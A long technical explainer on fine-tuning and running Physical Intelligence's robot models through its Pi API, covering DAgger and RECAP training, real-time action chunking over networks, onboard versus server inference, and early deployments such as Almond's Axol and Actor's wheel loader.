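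If the firm then trains a new version that succeeds in 18 of 20 trials, the range for its true success rate is about 70 to 97 per cent, so the improvement could easily be luck. To have a good chance of telling a true 80 per cent from a true 90 per cent, the firm needs about 200 trials of each version. That takes two hours per version at 100 boxes an hour, but about 33 hours for a task that takes ten minutes.

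Twenty trials are still worth running because they can show where the robot goes wrong. If three of the four failures happen while the robot closes the last flap, the firm knows to examine that step, even with only a rough idea of the overall success rate. The firm should also alternate between the old and new versions during the test, since a new delivery of stiffer cardboard could otherwise make the better version look worse.

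### Learning from failures

The simplest remedy is to record more demonstrations of whatever went wrong. PI describes this method for the API, and it works best when the robot meets something missing from the data, such as a new size of carton. The firm already has the equipment and the trained operators. But people have to guess which awkward situations the robot will get into, and they often guess wrong.

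These situations matter because small chances of error add up. If the robot switches to a new chunk every half-second, it does so 120 times in a one-minute task. If each switch carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of an error the robot can't yet recover from, about 11 per cent of attempts fail. If the robot learns to recover from half of those errors, the failure rate drops to about 6 per cent.

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, collects training examples that start from the current policy's own errors. In PI's version, the robot works by itself while an expert watches. If the robot makes a mistake, such as letting a flap slip, the expert takes over, corrects it and hands back control. The correction goes into the dataset, and the developer retrains the model.

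Amin and colleagues point out the limits of the method. Taking over in the middle of a movement is disruptive, and even experts don't correct consistently. Corrections fix large mistakes well but do little for finer qualities such as speed. If a robot packs every box correctly in two minutes, the expert has nothing to correct, even though the robot is too slow for the firm.

Reinforcement learning can deal with that, because it also uses the attempts in which nobody intervened. PI's method, RECAP, needs a person to mark each attempt as a success or a failure. From that mark, the computer gives every time step a reward:

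$$r_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{at the last step of a success}\\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step of a failure}\\ -1 & \text{at every other step}\end{cases}$$

In a successful attempt, the rewards from any moment to the end add up to minus the number of steps left. In a failed attempt, the sum is much lower because $C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large number. PI trains a second network, the value function $V$, to predict this sum from the camera images and the instruction.

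The computer can then work out whether a stretch of movement went better or worse than expected. This difference is the advantage:

$$A_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the robot observes at time $t$, and $N$ is the length of the stretch in steps. Say the robot is halfway through a box and the value function predicts 1,000 more steps, or 20 seconds. One second later, after 50 steps, it predicts 900 more. The advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, so the robot is one second ahead of the earlier prediction. If a flap slips instead and the prediction rises to 1,400, the advantage is −450.

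PI labels movements above a certain threshold "Advantage: positive" and the rest "Advantage: negative", and includes the label in the model's prompt during training. It always labels human corrections positive because it assumes the expert knew what to do. When the robot is working, the prompt contains the positive label. π0.7's quality scores use the same idea.

*ExToken* (2026), a paper on a different way to fine-tune robot models, classifies RECAP as offline reinforcement learning, which trains on stored attempts. The robot collects a batch, PI retrains the model, and the robot tries again. This would fit an upload service well, since the customer could send a day's attempts and get a retrained model back. A method that updated the model while the robot worked would need a much closer link between the robot and PI's computers.

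In each round, PI starts again from the pre-trained model and trains it on all the data collected for the task so far, because it found that this avoids drift over several rounds. A firm that plans to use RECAP should therefore keep all its recordings.

### How well RECAP worked for PI

Amin and colleagues tested π*0.6 on laundry, espresso and box-building, and compared it with a version that had learned each task only from demonstrations. On espresso and a mixed pile of laundry, π*0.6 had more than twice the throughput of that version and about half the failure rate. Its success rate was above 90 per cent on everything except the mixed laundry. In a longer run, the robot made espresso for 13 hours.

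They also followed three tasks over two rounds of training:

| Task | Attempts in each round | Result after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 300, without help | Throughput up 50% |
| Build and label a box | 600 without help, 360 with corrections | Throughput doubled; about 90% success at folding and at labelling |
| Fold one T-shirt with the collar facing up | 600, without help | 97% success |

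The T-shirt collar test is the most encouraging case for a customer whose robot keeps making one particular mistake. PI deliberately laid the shirt out in a way that often made the older policy fold it wrongly. The robot then learned from its own attempts to avoid the mistake, with no new demonstrations or corrections. But the test was narrow, using a single shirt that always started flat on the table.

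This can take a lot of robot time. The box-building robot made 1,920 attempts over two rounds. At the full ten minutes each, that would be 320 hours, or 40 eight-hour days for a firm with one robot. Throughput fell after the first round before doubling in the second, so a firm that watched only its boxes per hour might have given up halfway.

The main comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the extra data. In another experiment, Amin and colleagues gave the same T-shirt and shorts data to two established reinforcement-learning methods, and both had far lower throughput than RECAP. One of them, PPO, needs the probability of each movement, which a flow-matching model doesn't readily provide. So the method itself seems to matter, at least on that task. This doesn't settle whether the same hours spent on new demonstrations would have helped as much, which is perhaps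 the more important question for a small firm.

RECAP still depends on people to judge the attempts, correct the robot and reset the scene. The robot mostly tries small variations on what it already does, so if it never opens the carton, it has no successes to learn from. The firm would need decent demonstrations first.

### Which methods the services offer

Dexmal has offered all three methods in its hosted service since 3 November 2026. Li explains how to combine them for robots that place parcels on a conveyor. The developer first trains the model on demonstrations, then records corrections when the robot goes off course and retrains with DAgger. For repeated failures, the service uses RECAP, training a value model for the task and scoring the recordings frame by frame. Developers can choose among the methods, and Dexmal gives them a guide to collecting the data.

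The guide may be as valuable as the algorithms, since Li estimates that only about a thousand people in China can use such training tools effectively on their own.

Dexmal reports that robots using its service handle more than 1,200 parcels an hour with an overall success rate above 99 per cent, and that some single-step tasks reached 100 per cent in testing. These are the company's own figures for particular robots and sites, and they don't show how much DAgger or RECAP contributed. At 99 per cent, a line handling 1,200 parcels an hour would have 12 failures an hour.

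The only method PI has publicly confirmed for the Pi API is fine-tuning on uploaded recordings, using failures to decide what to record next. Neither Li nor 钛媒体 lists DAgger or RECAP among the API's functions. PI invented RECAP and may well offer it to some beta users, but for now a Chinese rival, not PI, openly sells it as part of a hosted service.

DAgger needs less from the Pi API than RECAP does. If the API accepts recordings in which a person takes over partway through, a developer can extract the corrections and upload them as ordinary demonstrations. RECAP needs the API to provide a way to mark each attempt as a success or failure, a value function trained on those marks, and a model that accepts the resulting labels. Without these, a developer can still use failed attempts to decide what to record, but uploading those attempts as ordinary demonstrations would teach the robot to repeat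 its mistakes.

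## Running the fine-tuned model over a network

After fine-tuning, the packing robot has to keep working while it sends images to Physical Intelligence's gateway and waits for its next movement commands.

### One cycle of hosted inference

The robot's computer collects the latest camera pictures, the positions of the joints and grippers, and the instruction, for example "close the left flap". It sends these to the server, which runs the model and returns an action chunk. A local controller, a program on or beside the robot, drives the motors towards each target position in the chunk in turn. Before the chunk runs out, the robot's computer sends new pictures and the cycle starts again.

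Physical Intelligence has publicly described the Pi API's gateway but not the details of this exchange, so the description above is based on how such systems generally work. Dexmal's service divides the job the same way, according to Li. When Physical Intelligence released openpi, it included example code for the robot's half.

Images make up nearly all the traffic. Three colour images of 224 by 224 pixels contain about 3.6 megabits, while the 700 numbers in a chunk take a few kilobytes. At 19 megabits a second, a plausible upload speed for a 4G mobile connection, the uncompressed images alone would take 190 milliseconds to send.

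Compression shortens this but can hurt the policy's performance. In *Offload or Overload*, Pohland, Foukas and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 to pass tape between two cheap robot arms and put it in a box. Their three cameras streamed lossless video at about 100 megabits a second. When the researchers compressed the video to 12 or 6.5 megabits a second, the robot succeeded less often.

### Why chunks make remote control possible

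If the model returned one movement at a time, a robot that takes 50 steps a second would need a reply every 20 milliseconds. Few internet connections could manage that reliably, even if the model responded instantly. A chunk of 50 steps lasts one second, so the robot needs far fewer replies and can keep moving while it waits for the next one.

Take an invented connection with a delay of 180 milliseconds. This is the whole time from the moment the cameras take their pictures to the moment the new chunk is ready for the controller, so it includes both the network and the model. In robot steps, the delay is

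$$d=\left\lfloor\frac{\delta}{\Delta t}\right\rfloor=\left\lfloor\frac{180}{20}\right\rfloor=9$$

where $\delta$ is the delay, $\Delta t$ is the length of a step, and the brackets mean rounding down.

The simplest software plays the whole chunk, stops, requests another and waits. The robot then moves for 1 second and stands still for 0.18 seconds, or about 15 per cent of the time. If the software plays only 25 steps of each chunk, to react sooner to new camera images, the robot stands still for about 26 per cent of the time. The pauses also produce motion that never appeared in the demonstrations, which can cause the policy to make mistakes.

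Requesting the next chunk while the robot is still moving is an obvious improvement, but the new chunk may not fit the old one. Suppose the old chunk takes the gripper round the left side of an open flap, and the new one, generated from fresh random noise, takes it round the right. If the controller switches halfway, the arm jerks sideways. Averaging the two would send the gripper straight into the flap.

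### Real-time chunking

PI addresses this with real-time chunking (RTC). *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) compares the method to filling in a missing part of a picture. The steps the robot will take before the new chunk arrives are already determined, so the software treats them as fixed and has the model fill in the rest to match.

With the nine-step delay, the packing robot might play 25 steps of a chunk and request the next one with 25 steps left. It will have played nine of those by the time the reply arrives, so the first nine steps of the new chunk must match the old plan. The old plan is a useful guide for the next 16 steps, but the model can change them in response to the new pictures. The last 25 steps go beyond the old plan, so the model can choose them freely.

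RTC gives each step a weight that determines how strongly the old plan applies:

$$W_i=\begin{cases}1 & i<d\\[2pt] c_i\,\dfrac{e^{c_i}-1}{e-1} & d\le i<H-s\\[2pt] 0 & i\ge H-s\end{cases}\qquad c_i=\frac{H-s-i}{H-s-d+1}$$

Here $H$ is the length of the chunk (50), $s$ is the number of steps the robot plays between requests (25), and $i$ counts the steps of the new chunk from zero. In the example, the first nine steps have a weight of 1. The weight then falls to 0.86 at the tenth step, 0.16 at the eighteenth and 0.002 at the twenty-fifth.

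The weights come into play during denoising. At each stage, the software estimates what the finished chunk will look like and adds a correction to the network's predicted direction:

$$\hat A=A^\tau+(1-\tau)\,v_\theta$$

$$v'=v_\theta+\min\!\left(\beta,\ \frac{\tau^2+(1-\tau)^2}{\tau(1-\tau)}\right)\left(Y-\hat A\right)^{\top}\mathrm{diag}(W)\,\frac{\partial \hat A}{\partial A^\tau}$$

$A^\tau$ and $v_\theta$ are the half-finished chunk and the predicted direction, as before. $Y$ is what remains of the old plan, $Y-\hat A$ is the gap between that and $\hat A$, and $W$ makes the gap count most in the early steps. The final term is a derivative that shows how to change the half-finished chunk to shrink the gap. The fraction would be infinite at the start, when $\tau=0$, so PI caps it at $\beta$. Without the cap, the method became unstable.

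RTC works with an existing flow-matching model without retraining. But in PI's tests with π0.5, calculating the derivative raised the model's computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds.

### How much delay the method tolerates

Black and colleagues tested RTC on a two-armed robot, with the model running on another computer on the local network. The network added 10 to 20 milliseconds of delay. To imitate a larger model or a distant server, they also ran tests with an extra 100 or 200 milliseconds, which brought the longest delay to a little over 300 milliseconds. The six tasks included folding laundry, plugging in a network cable and lighting a candle with a match. Across all methods and delays, the robot made 480 attempts, which took 28 hours.

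RTC completed work just as fast with the longest delay as with the shortest, while the stop-and-wait method slowed steadily as the delay grew. That method carried out 25 steps at a time, so the robot would have stood still for about 15 per cent of the time at the shortest delay and 37 per cent at the longest. Two versions of averaging could not run with the added delays because the arms shook so much that the robot's protective stop shut them down.

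RTC was still faster than stop-and-wait after PI subtracted the pauses, because the robot made fewer mistakes and needed fewer retries. Final success rates differed widely on the match task, where the robot had only one try. PI ran only ten attempts per task at each setting, so the results for single tasks are rough, but RTC's overall advantage at the two longer delays was statistically significant.

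The added delay was constant, though, while delays on real networks vary. RTC uses the longest of the last few delays as its forecast for the next one, which is sensible for ordinary variation but can't predict a sudden stall.

Pohland and colleagues also used RTC but had less success with long delays. The robot passed the tape and boxed it in 80 per cent of attempts with a data-centre processor that took about 60 milliseconds per chunk. On a Jetson Orin AGX, a small computer that fits inside a robot, each chunk took about 440 milliseconds and success fell to 30 per cent. The robot ran out of movements before the next chunk was ready, so it visibly stopped and started. A 50-step chunk should last longer than 440 milliseconds at normal robot speeds, so the timing of the software's requests probably mattered too.

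They also reported a fall from 80 to 70 per cent when they added a network delay averaging only 10 milliseconds each way. With 20 attempts per setting, as in their other tests, that is a difference of two attempts and could easily be due to chance. The fall to 30 per cent is much harder to explain by chance.

### Training the model to expect delay

In December 2025, PI published a cheaper version. Black, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, moved the work from the running robot to the training job. For each training example, the computer picks a random delay $d$ and leaves the first $d$ steps of the recorded movement free of noise:

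$$A_i^\tau=\begin{cases}A_i & i<d\\ \tau A_i+(1-\tau)\,\varepsilon_i & i\ge d\end{cases}$$

Training counts error only on the later steps, so the network learns to continue a movement that has already begun. When the robot is working, the software gives the network the steps the robot is about to carry out.

PI fine-tuned π0.6 this way for box-building and espresso and ran it on a remote server with an H100, a data-centre processor. The average delay was 108 milliseconds, compared with 135 for the older method. The two methods had about the same success and speed, and both were faster than stop-and-wait. In a simulated benchmark, the new method did better than the older one at long delays.

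Training must cover the delays the robot will encounter. PI trained with delays of 0 to 10 steps, which covers up to 200 milliseconds at 50 steps a second. The packing firm's nine-step delay falls within that range, but a 300-millisecond connection would need 15 steps. It would make sense for a hosted service to measure the customer's connection before fine-tuning.

It is unclear whether the Pi API uses either version. Li cites PI's chunking research to explain why remote robot models have become practical, but doesn't say that the API includes it. The API probably uses something similar, since PI has already tested the newer version with a remote server and can add it during fine-tuning to a model that was pre-trained without it. Developers should check before writing a control program, because the answer affects which steps the robot's software must send and when it must switch chunks.

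### The distance to the server

Modal (2026), a cloud-computing company, has described how PI runs some of its own robots remotely on Modal's processors. Ordinary internet connections use a protocol called TCP, which delivers data strictly in order, so one missing packet delays everything behind it and can hold up a robot's next movement. Modal and PI instead built a channel on QUIC, a newer protocol. The robot opens the channel once and then uses it continuously to send and receive data. Modal reports that the network added only 10 to 15 milliseconds of delay.

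Modal is advertising its own service here, and PI chose servers close to its robots. Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip between Tokyo and San Francisco takes at least 83 milliseconds, or four steps, not counting the time to run the model. PI may use the same channel for the API, but Modal describes its use only with PI's own robots.

PI wrote in its launch post that most of the applications it showed, in places from Japan to Switzerland and across the United States, used cloud-hosted inference through the API. It isn't clear which applications were the exceptions or where their models ran. Some early users had connection problems that PI didn't describe, which could have been anything from weak Wi-Fi in a warehouse to a firewall that blocked the gateway. The list of applications shows that remote control can work across quite different sites,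 but it doesn't include how often a robot had to stop.

### When the connection fails

Suppose the packing robot requests a new chunk with half a second of movement left, and the network then stalls for 1.5 seconds:

| Time after the request | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The robot sends its pictures and has 25 steps left |
| 0.5 s | The last step ends and the robot has no commands |
| 1.5 s | The reply arrives |

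The robot has no commands for one second. By then the reply is also out of date, because its 50 steps cover only the second after the pictures were taken. If the controller ran them anyway, the gripper might reach for a flap that has since sprung open. The local software should discard the chunk, take new pictures and send a new request, which adds another 0.18 seconds on a healthy connection.

One such stall a minute would take up about 2 per cent of the firm's working time. The effect on the carton during the stop is a bigger problem.

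Requesting the next chunk earlier protects against longer delays. With a nine-step delay, a new chunk still has 41 steps to play when it arrives. If the robot requests the next one immediately, it can tolerate a delay of 0.82 seconds instead of 0.5. This means more requests, which add network traffic and work for the server. A 1.5-second stall would still leave a gap between chunks.

The local software therefore needs to handle an empty queue. It should slow the arms before the last step so they don't stop abruptly, then hold them in place. Dexmal's local software can also retry failed requests, according to Li. A retry helps if one message was lost but not if the warehouse Wi-Fi is down, so the robot should call a person after a few seconds of failed retries.

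Holding still isn't always the safest choice. It suits a robot arm that follows target positions, as PI's did in the RTC tests, because the arm can keep its last position. But a robot pressing on something may need to ease off, and a vehicle on a slope needs its brakes. If the packing robot is lifting a heavy item, it should keep its grip. The developer has to choose the response for each machine because a general model provider can't know every machine.

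Safety stops belong on the robot because a stop command from the server can't get through a broken connection. Delay also matters, because a gripper moving at half a metre a second with half a second of movement left can travel up to 25 centimetres before its queue runs out. If a worker reaches into its path, a sensor wired to the local controller has to stop the arm at once. The protective stop that ended PI's averaging tests worked this way and didn't depend on the model detecting a problem.

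In *TWIRL #23*, a guide to inference for robots, Carr (2026) similarly distinguishes between layers of control. Some delay is acceptable in the layer that chooses the next task, but not in a reflex that avoids a collision. Even when both run on the robot, they can compete for the same processor. NVIDIA now lets developers split its Jetson Thor, a more powerful onboard computer than the Orin, into two isolated parts, so that control and safety programs keep their share of computing power when a large model is busy.

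### Running the model on the robot

A model that runs on the robot doesn't depend on the internet. According to Modal, PI normally trains its models in the cloud, then downloads them to processors attached to each of its robots. Anyone can run PI's open models locally too. Jetson AI Lab's tutorial *OpenPi π₀.₅ on Jetson Thor* explains how to run π0.5 on that computer with less precise numbers, which saves memory and time.

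PI has publicly described only hosted inference for models fine-tuned through the API. It is unclear whether customers can download the fine-tuned model or run it on an on-site server, which some potential customers want. If they can't do either, the packing firm would have to choose between a newer model that needs a connection and an older one that doesn't.

Onboard computers have been getting faster at running the open models. In July 2026, a Peking University team released Jetson-PI, software that raised the control rate on a Jetson Orin 8.66-fold, according to 机器之心's *让VLA真正跑上机器人* (2026). A gain that large suggests that software caused much of the earlier slowness.

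On 4 December, Multiverse Computing, a company that compresses AI models, released Ash, a version of π0.5 that is about 60 per cent smaller. It runs on a Jetson Orin Nano Super, a small computer with 8 gigabytes of memory. The original π0.5 has 3.62 billion parameters, which take up 7.2 gigabytes even at two bytes each, leaving little memory for the operating system and images. EconoTimes' *Hugging Face blog reports smaller Ash robot models fit on board* (2026) reports that the original ran out of memory at full precision with Multiverse's software. PyTorch's team had already run it on the same board with a custom setup, so compression is not the only way to make it fit.

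According to Multiverse's own post, quoted in らぼまる's *Multiverse Computing、Ash公開 エッジPC動作、推論高速化* (2026), Ash takes 40 to 50 per cent less time than the original and uses half the memory. In simulation, it also completed 30.8 per cent of attempts at household tasks, against the original's 20.5 per cent, but most of that gain came from extra training data. Barlark's *Ash Fits on the Robot. The Benchmark Lead Is Mostly Homework* (2026), a commentary written by an AI model, cites a fairer comparison from the post. On another benchmark, the compressed model without the extra task training scored 53.9 per cent and the original 53.7. Compression therefore seems to have barely reduced performance, at least in simulation. Multiverse has yet to compare the two on a physical robot.

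Ash produces about four chunks a second on the small board, or one every 250 milliseconds. That is more than twice the delay PI measured with its remote server. A local model can therefore be slower than a remote one, but its delay doesn't depend on Wi-Fi, and real-time chunking can hide a steady delay of that length quite well.

### Why larger models favour servers

Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, calculated how many chunks a second different processors could produce for π0 and for imaginary larger versions of it:

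| Model size (parameters) | Jetson Thor, on the robot | RTX 4090, a consumer card | B100, in a data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion (π0) | 19.0 | 32.2 | 314.4 |
| 9.1 billion | 3.9 | 8.0 | 73.6 |
| 16.7 billion | 2.1 | Doesn't fit | 39.7 |
| 81.3 billion | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit | 9.6 |

These limits are theoretical and exclude network delay. On the RTX 4090, well-tuned software reached 73 to 83 per cent of them. Ordinary software may fall much further short. Pohland and colleagues measured 144 milliseconds per chunk for π0.5 on a Jetson Thor, while the calculated limit for the similar π0 is 53 milliseconds.

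π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters, so a Thor could probably still run it, though the separate model that draws its subgoal images would add to the load. Memory of past images also makes a difference. When Jiang and colleagues gave π0 a thousand earlier moments to consider, the calculated time on a Thor rose to 768 milliseconds, against 85 on a B100. A robot that must remember how many scoops of coffee it has added may need a server even if the model itself is small.

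Jiang and colleagues concluded that a server usually replies faster than an onboard computer, unless the robot has a slow mobile connection or the data centre is far away. They considered only speed, not what happens when the connection drops.

Running the model on a server also extends a mobile robot's battery life. Pohland and colleagues give the example of a robot with a 216-watt-hour battery, whose motors and sensors draw 30 watts. It would run for six hours with a 6-watt computer that only passes data along, but for only a little over two with an onboard computer drawing 70 watts. The firm's packing robot stands in one place and can use mains power, so battery life hardly matters for it.

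One server can also work for several robots, because each needs it only in short bursts. In the same study, a single A100, an older data-centre processor, took 158 milliseconds to produce chunks for four robots together, compared with 63 for one. But π0.5 took 75 to 230 per cent longer when the processor also had to build a map from video, under two common ways of dividing the work.

The firm could keep the larger processor and avoid the internet by putting the server in the same building. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) recommends this setup for factories. The firm would still depend on its own Wi-Fi unless it connected the fixed packing robot by cable.

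Another option is to divide the work between a remote model and the robot. *VLA-ULAP* (2026) describes a system that calls a large remote model only occasionally and uses a tiny predictor on the robot to supply movements in between. This differs from splitting one large model across the network, which Jiang and colleagues found was often slower than running everything on the robot because the two halves must exchange so much data. A small local predictor might also keep a robot moving through a short network stall, but it becomes less trustworthy the longer it works without the large model.

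## Robots and tasks the API has been used on

PI doesn't appear to have published a list of robots that work with the Pi API or a set of minimum requirements, though developers in the beta may have received both. The best public guide is the set of examples in PI's launch post, which range from a wheel loader in Utah to a pair of robot arms in San Francisco.

These robots vary much more than those in PI's π0.7 paper, where every arm had a simple two-fingered gripper. But the examples don't show that one model can control all these machines without being adapted. In its profile of Physical Intelligence, Sacra treats them as evidence that PI can adapt its models with partner companies, which seems right. A firm whose robot resembles one of the examples should still expect to record its own data.

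### What a robot has to provide

The steps of the service imply most of the requirements. The model needs camera images and joint positions, so the robot must have cameras and software that reads its joints. For fine-tuning, the developer needs a way to steer the robot through the task and record it. To run the result, the robot needs a network connection and a controller that accepts a series of target positions from outside. The controller requirement could rule out some older industrial arms, which only run programs in the manufacturer's own language.

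Axol, a two-armed robot from the start-up Almond, shows what this looks like in practice. Almond used it with the API and publishes the robot's control software:

| Need | What Axol's software provides |
|---|---|
| Images | Streaming from the robot's cameras |
| Joint positions and commands | A direct connection to the motors over CAN, a wiring standard also common in cars |
| Demonstrations | Steering with virtual-reality equipment |
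| Usable training data | A link to LeRobot, the library whose format openpi uses |

When an operator steers a robot through virtual reality, the equipment measures where the operator's hands are, and the software calculates joint angles for the motors that put the grippers in the same place. This calculation, called inverse kinematics, goes wrong near certain arm positions called singularities.

A nearly straight arm is the simplest case. Take an arm with two equal segments of length $L$ and an elbow bent by an angle $\theta$, where zero means straight. The distance from shoulder to gripper is

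$$r = 2L\cos\frac{\theta}{2}$$

and the speed at which it changes is

$$\dot r = -L\sin\left(\frac{\theta}{2}\right)\dot\theta$$

where $\dot\theta$ is the speed of the elbow. With segments of 43 centimetres, pulling the gripper in at 10 centimetres a second takes an elbow speed of 19 degrees a second when the elbow is bent at a right angle. When the bend is only 10 degrees, it takes 153 degrees a second. The arm may lag or lurch, and the recording then contains a movement the operator never intended.

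Each of Axol's arms has seven joints. Six numbers are enough to describe a gripper's position and angle, so the extra joint lets the arm hold the gripper still while the elbow moves. This avoids some singularities, though not the one that occurs when the arm is fully extended.

A different number of joints also changes the data. Axol needs 16 numbers per step instead of the 14 that PI's open π0 uses for two arms, so a 50-step chunk grows from 700 to 800 numbers. A wheel loader may need only four, for steering, speed, the lifting arm and the bucket. The count is probably not the main obstacle, since software can easily rearrange a list of numbers.

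How closely the robot resembles those in the model's pre-training matters more. Li argues that changes in an arm's reach, its gripper or its camera positions determine whether a developer is adapting existing skills or almost teaching the robot from scratch. PI's rival Dream Labs says its model can control unfamiliar robots without fine-tuning, but it mainly means robots with two arms and parallel grippers. Li advises developers to test the model on their own task even if the provider officially supports their robot. A list from PI would therefore save some developers a wasted application, but they still wouldn't know how well their robot would work.

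Researcher 硅基漫步 told AIX财经, whose article 钛媒体 republished, that many hardware companies would rather use the API to connect their robots to PI's model than build a modelling team. The researcher said these companies want to see how much their robots can do with a better model.

### Who has used it

PI divides its examples into two groups. It worked closely with some companies to learn how well its models adapt to different tasks, hardware and places. It gave others early access to see whether they could improve their robots on their own. Only the early-access companies test the API as a self-service product, because PI's engineers could help the close collaborators choose data or diagnose a failure.

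The only measured results for Weave and Ultra are from February, when PI was working directly with both companies. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reported these results. If a cell in the table below is blank, the company may still have published that detail elsewhere.

| Company | Robot | Task | Group | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
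| Actor | Wheel loader | Load a dump truck | Collaborator | Commercial use with nobody in the machine |
| AgRobotics | | | Collaborator | |
| CloudChef | | | Collaborator | |
| Unnamed dairy partner | | | Collaborator | |
| Weave | | Fold laundry | Collaborator | Worked autonomously 92% of the time (February) |
| Ultra | | Pack online orders | Both | 165 products an hour (February) |
| Almond | Axol, with two arms | Deburr spacers | Early user | Model in use after four days of iteration |
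| Argon Robotics | | | Early user | |
| Chef Robotics | | | Early user | |
| Deft | | | Early user | |
| Dream Machines | | | Early user | |
| Formic | | | Early user | |
| Foundry | | | Early user | |
| Frontier Machines | | | Early user | |
| General Instinct | | | Early user | |
| Intuition.dev | | | Early user | |
| Omakase | | | Early user | |
| Robot.com | R-noid, with two arms on a wheeled base | Packing, picking and folding | Early user | About 70% autonomy expected at first (June) |
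| Yondu | | | Early user | |
| Hackathon | | | Early user | |

The groups are not fully separate, since Ultra is in both. The file names of PI's pictures mention a conveyor in one case and a box in the other, so Ultra may have worked on one task with PI and another by itself. Even so, it came to the API knowing how PI trains and tests a model. Robot.com had also worked with PI before, and Formic was helping Robot.com's customers deploy their robots. Their experience is less useful for judging how a complete newcomer would do.

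The hackathon could be a good test of what a newcomer can do with the API, since such events usually last only a day or two. PI shows it under Actor's logo, but it is unclear what the participants built or whether they had used PI's models before.

### Almond's robot works on its own parts

Almond is the clearest case of a company using the API by itself. It was founded in 2025 with a team of four, according to its job advertisement. In *Axol*, the post introducing its robot, Almond wrote that it had spent a year putting other makers' robots into factories and grocery stores, and that they kept breaking. Cables failed, the arms couldn't reach or lift enough, and collecting data was too difficult, so Almond built its own robot.

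The company wants Axol to build itself eventually. For now, the robot deburrs spacers used in its own assembly. A spacer holds two parts a fixed distance apart, and deburring removes the small sharp ridges that cutting leaves on an edge. PI's video shows Axol deburring spacers at normal speed, using a model Almond obtained after four days of iterating with the API.

Deburring is a decent test for a robot policy because the tool has to stay in contact with the edge and press with the right force, since too little leaves the ridge and too much can damage the part. Some burrs may be too small for the robot's cameras to see, so a person might have to check the finished spacers by touch. But the parts in one assembly are nearly identical and the workplace stays the same, whereas the packing firm's robot has to handle a much more varied mix of goods.

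Four days is impressively short, but Almond had a big head start because its staff had designed the arms and written the software that records demonstrations. They knew where to look if a joint reading was wrong. A firm using a new robot built by another company could easily spend four days just getting the cameras and motors to work together.

But the firm could buy the same robot. Coward's *Almond Wants to Put Their Dual-Arm Axol Robot on Your Assembly Line* lists it at $7,999, or $11,999 with a base, three cameras and an onboard computer. It has a reach of 86 centimetres, and each arm can apparently handle about 2 kilograms, which would be enough for many small parcels but not for a case of drinks.

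Coward's one reservation is about the construction, which uses standard aluminium profiles, steel tube and 3D-printed plastic. These materials keep the price down and let Almond change the design quickly, but they also make the robot look home-made. The construction could also affect a trained policy, because if a plastic part bends or a joint loosens over months of use, the gripper ends up slightly away from its position in the recordings. Coward sees the open software as some protection for buyers, because the robots should remain usable even if Almond fails.

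It is unclear how many spacers Axol finishes in an hour, how many it ruins or whether someone hands it the parts. Almond was probably right to start with its own assembly line, where the people who trained the model can watch it fail and a ruined spacer doesn't affect a customer.

### Actor's wheel loader

Actor makes autonomous heavy machinery. In a video that Physical Intelligence shows at twice normal speed, Actor's wheel loader in Utah scoops up material and tips it into a dump truck. Physical Intelligence describes this as a real commercial deployment with no operator inside the machine.

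The loader work is the strongest sign that PI's models can be useful far beyond the robots in its own laboratory. A loader has no gripper, and the whole vehicle moves while it works. The bucket can block the view of the pile just as it starts to dig, and a push that fills the bucket in loose sand may stall in wet clay. Training data collected mostly from light robot arms would include few examples of these conditions.

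But it isn't clear how much of the job the PI model does. It might control everything from driving into the pile to tipping the bucket, or it might work only the bucket while Actor's own software steers and watches for people. Robot.com splits the work roughly this way, using another company's system for navigation. Actor might reasonably do the same, since a mistake with a loader can kill someone.

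"No operator inside" is also consistent with someone watching from a control room, ready to take over, as Ultra's remote staff do with its packing robots. This would be a sensible arrangement. It may keep that person away from dust and falling rock, and it would save a great deal of labour if one person watched five loaders, though none if each loader needed its own watcher.

Controlling the loader over a network connection would need particular care, because at 7 kilometres an hour it covers almost two metres in the one second that a 50-step chunk lasts. If the connection failed and the loader carried on with its last commands, it could hit the truck. However, Actor may be one of the examples that ran without cloud inference.

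Actor worked closely with PI, so its success is weak evidence that another machinery company could get the same result through the API alone. Such a company would probably do well to start with one pile, one truck and a person who can stop the machine.

### Robot.com's R-noid

Robot.com gives the most figures, although they predate the API beta. The company, formerly called Kiwibot, is known for small delivery robots on university campuses. On 22 June 2026 it launched R-noid, a humanoid robot with wheels instead of legs. According to the press release *Robot.com Launches R-noid* (2026), the robot has two arms with seven joints each, a torso with four joints and a base that can move in any direction. It can reach from the floor to a height of 1.9 metres.

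If each hand needs one number to open and close, the arms, hands and torso together need 20 numbers per step. The base would add three more, for moving forwards, moving sideways and turning. But PI's model may not control the base, because the robotics company FieldAI provides the navigation.

The press release names the model as π0.7, so at least one company could use π0.7 on a commercial product months before the API opened, even though PI has never released the model for download. Robot.com may plausibly use the same model or a newer one through the API, but its June announcement came too early to confirm this.

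It also leaves open where the model ran. Robot.com says its robots carry NVIDIA Jetson computers, which handle perception, planning and control on board to keep delays short. That description covers the whole fleet, including the delivery robots, so it may not apply to π0.7. If R-noid ran π0.7 on board, Robot.com had an arrangement that PI has not publicly offered to API customers.

By June, Robot.com had placed fewer than 40 R-noids with about a dozen customers, according to The Next Web's *Delivery robot startup Robot.com bets its next act on wheeled humanoids*. One works at the Harbor Links golf course in New York, where it loads food into delivery robots and helps staff pack orders. Robot.com said that R-noid could do 19 tasks and that its packing version was moving towards production at a large food factory. It didn't say how many of those tasks customers were already using it for.

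Getting a robot to work at a new site takes 8 to 12 weeks. Robot.com visits the site, chooses the tasks with the customer, records data and fine-tunes the model. Felipe Chavez, its chief executive, said some tasks need 50 hours of data before the robot can work independently. The amount depends on the task's complexity, according to 智东西's report on the same interview.

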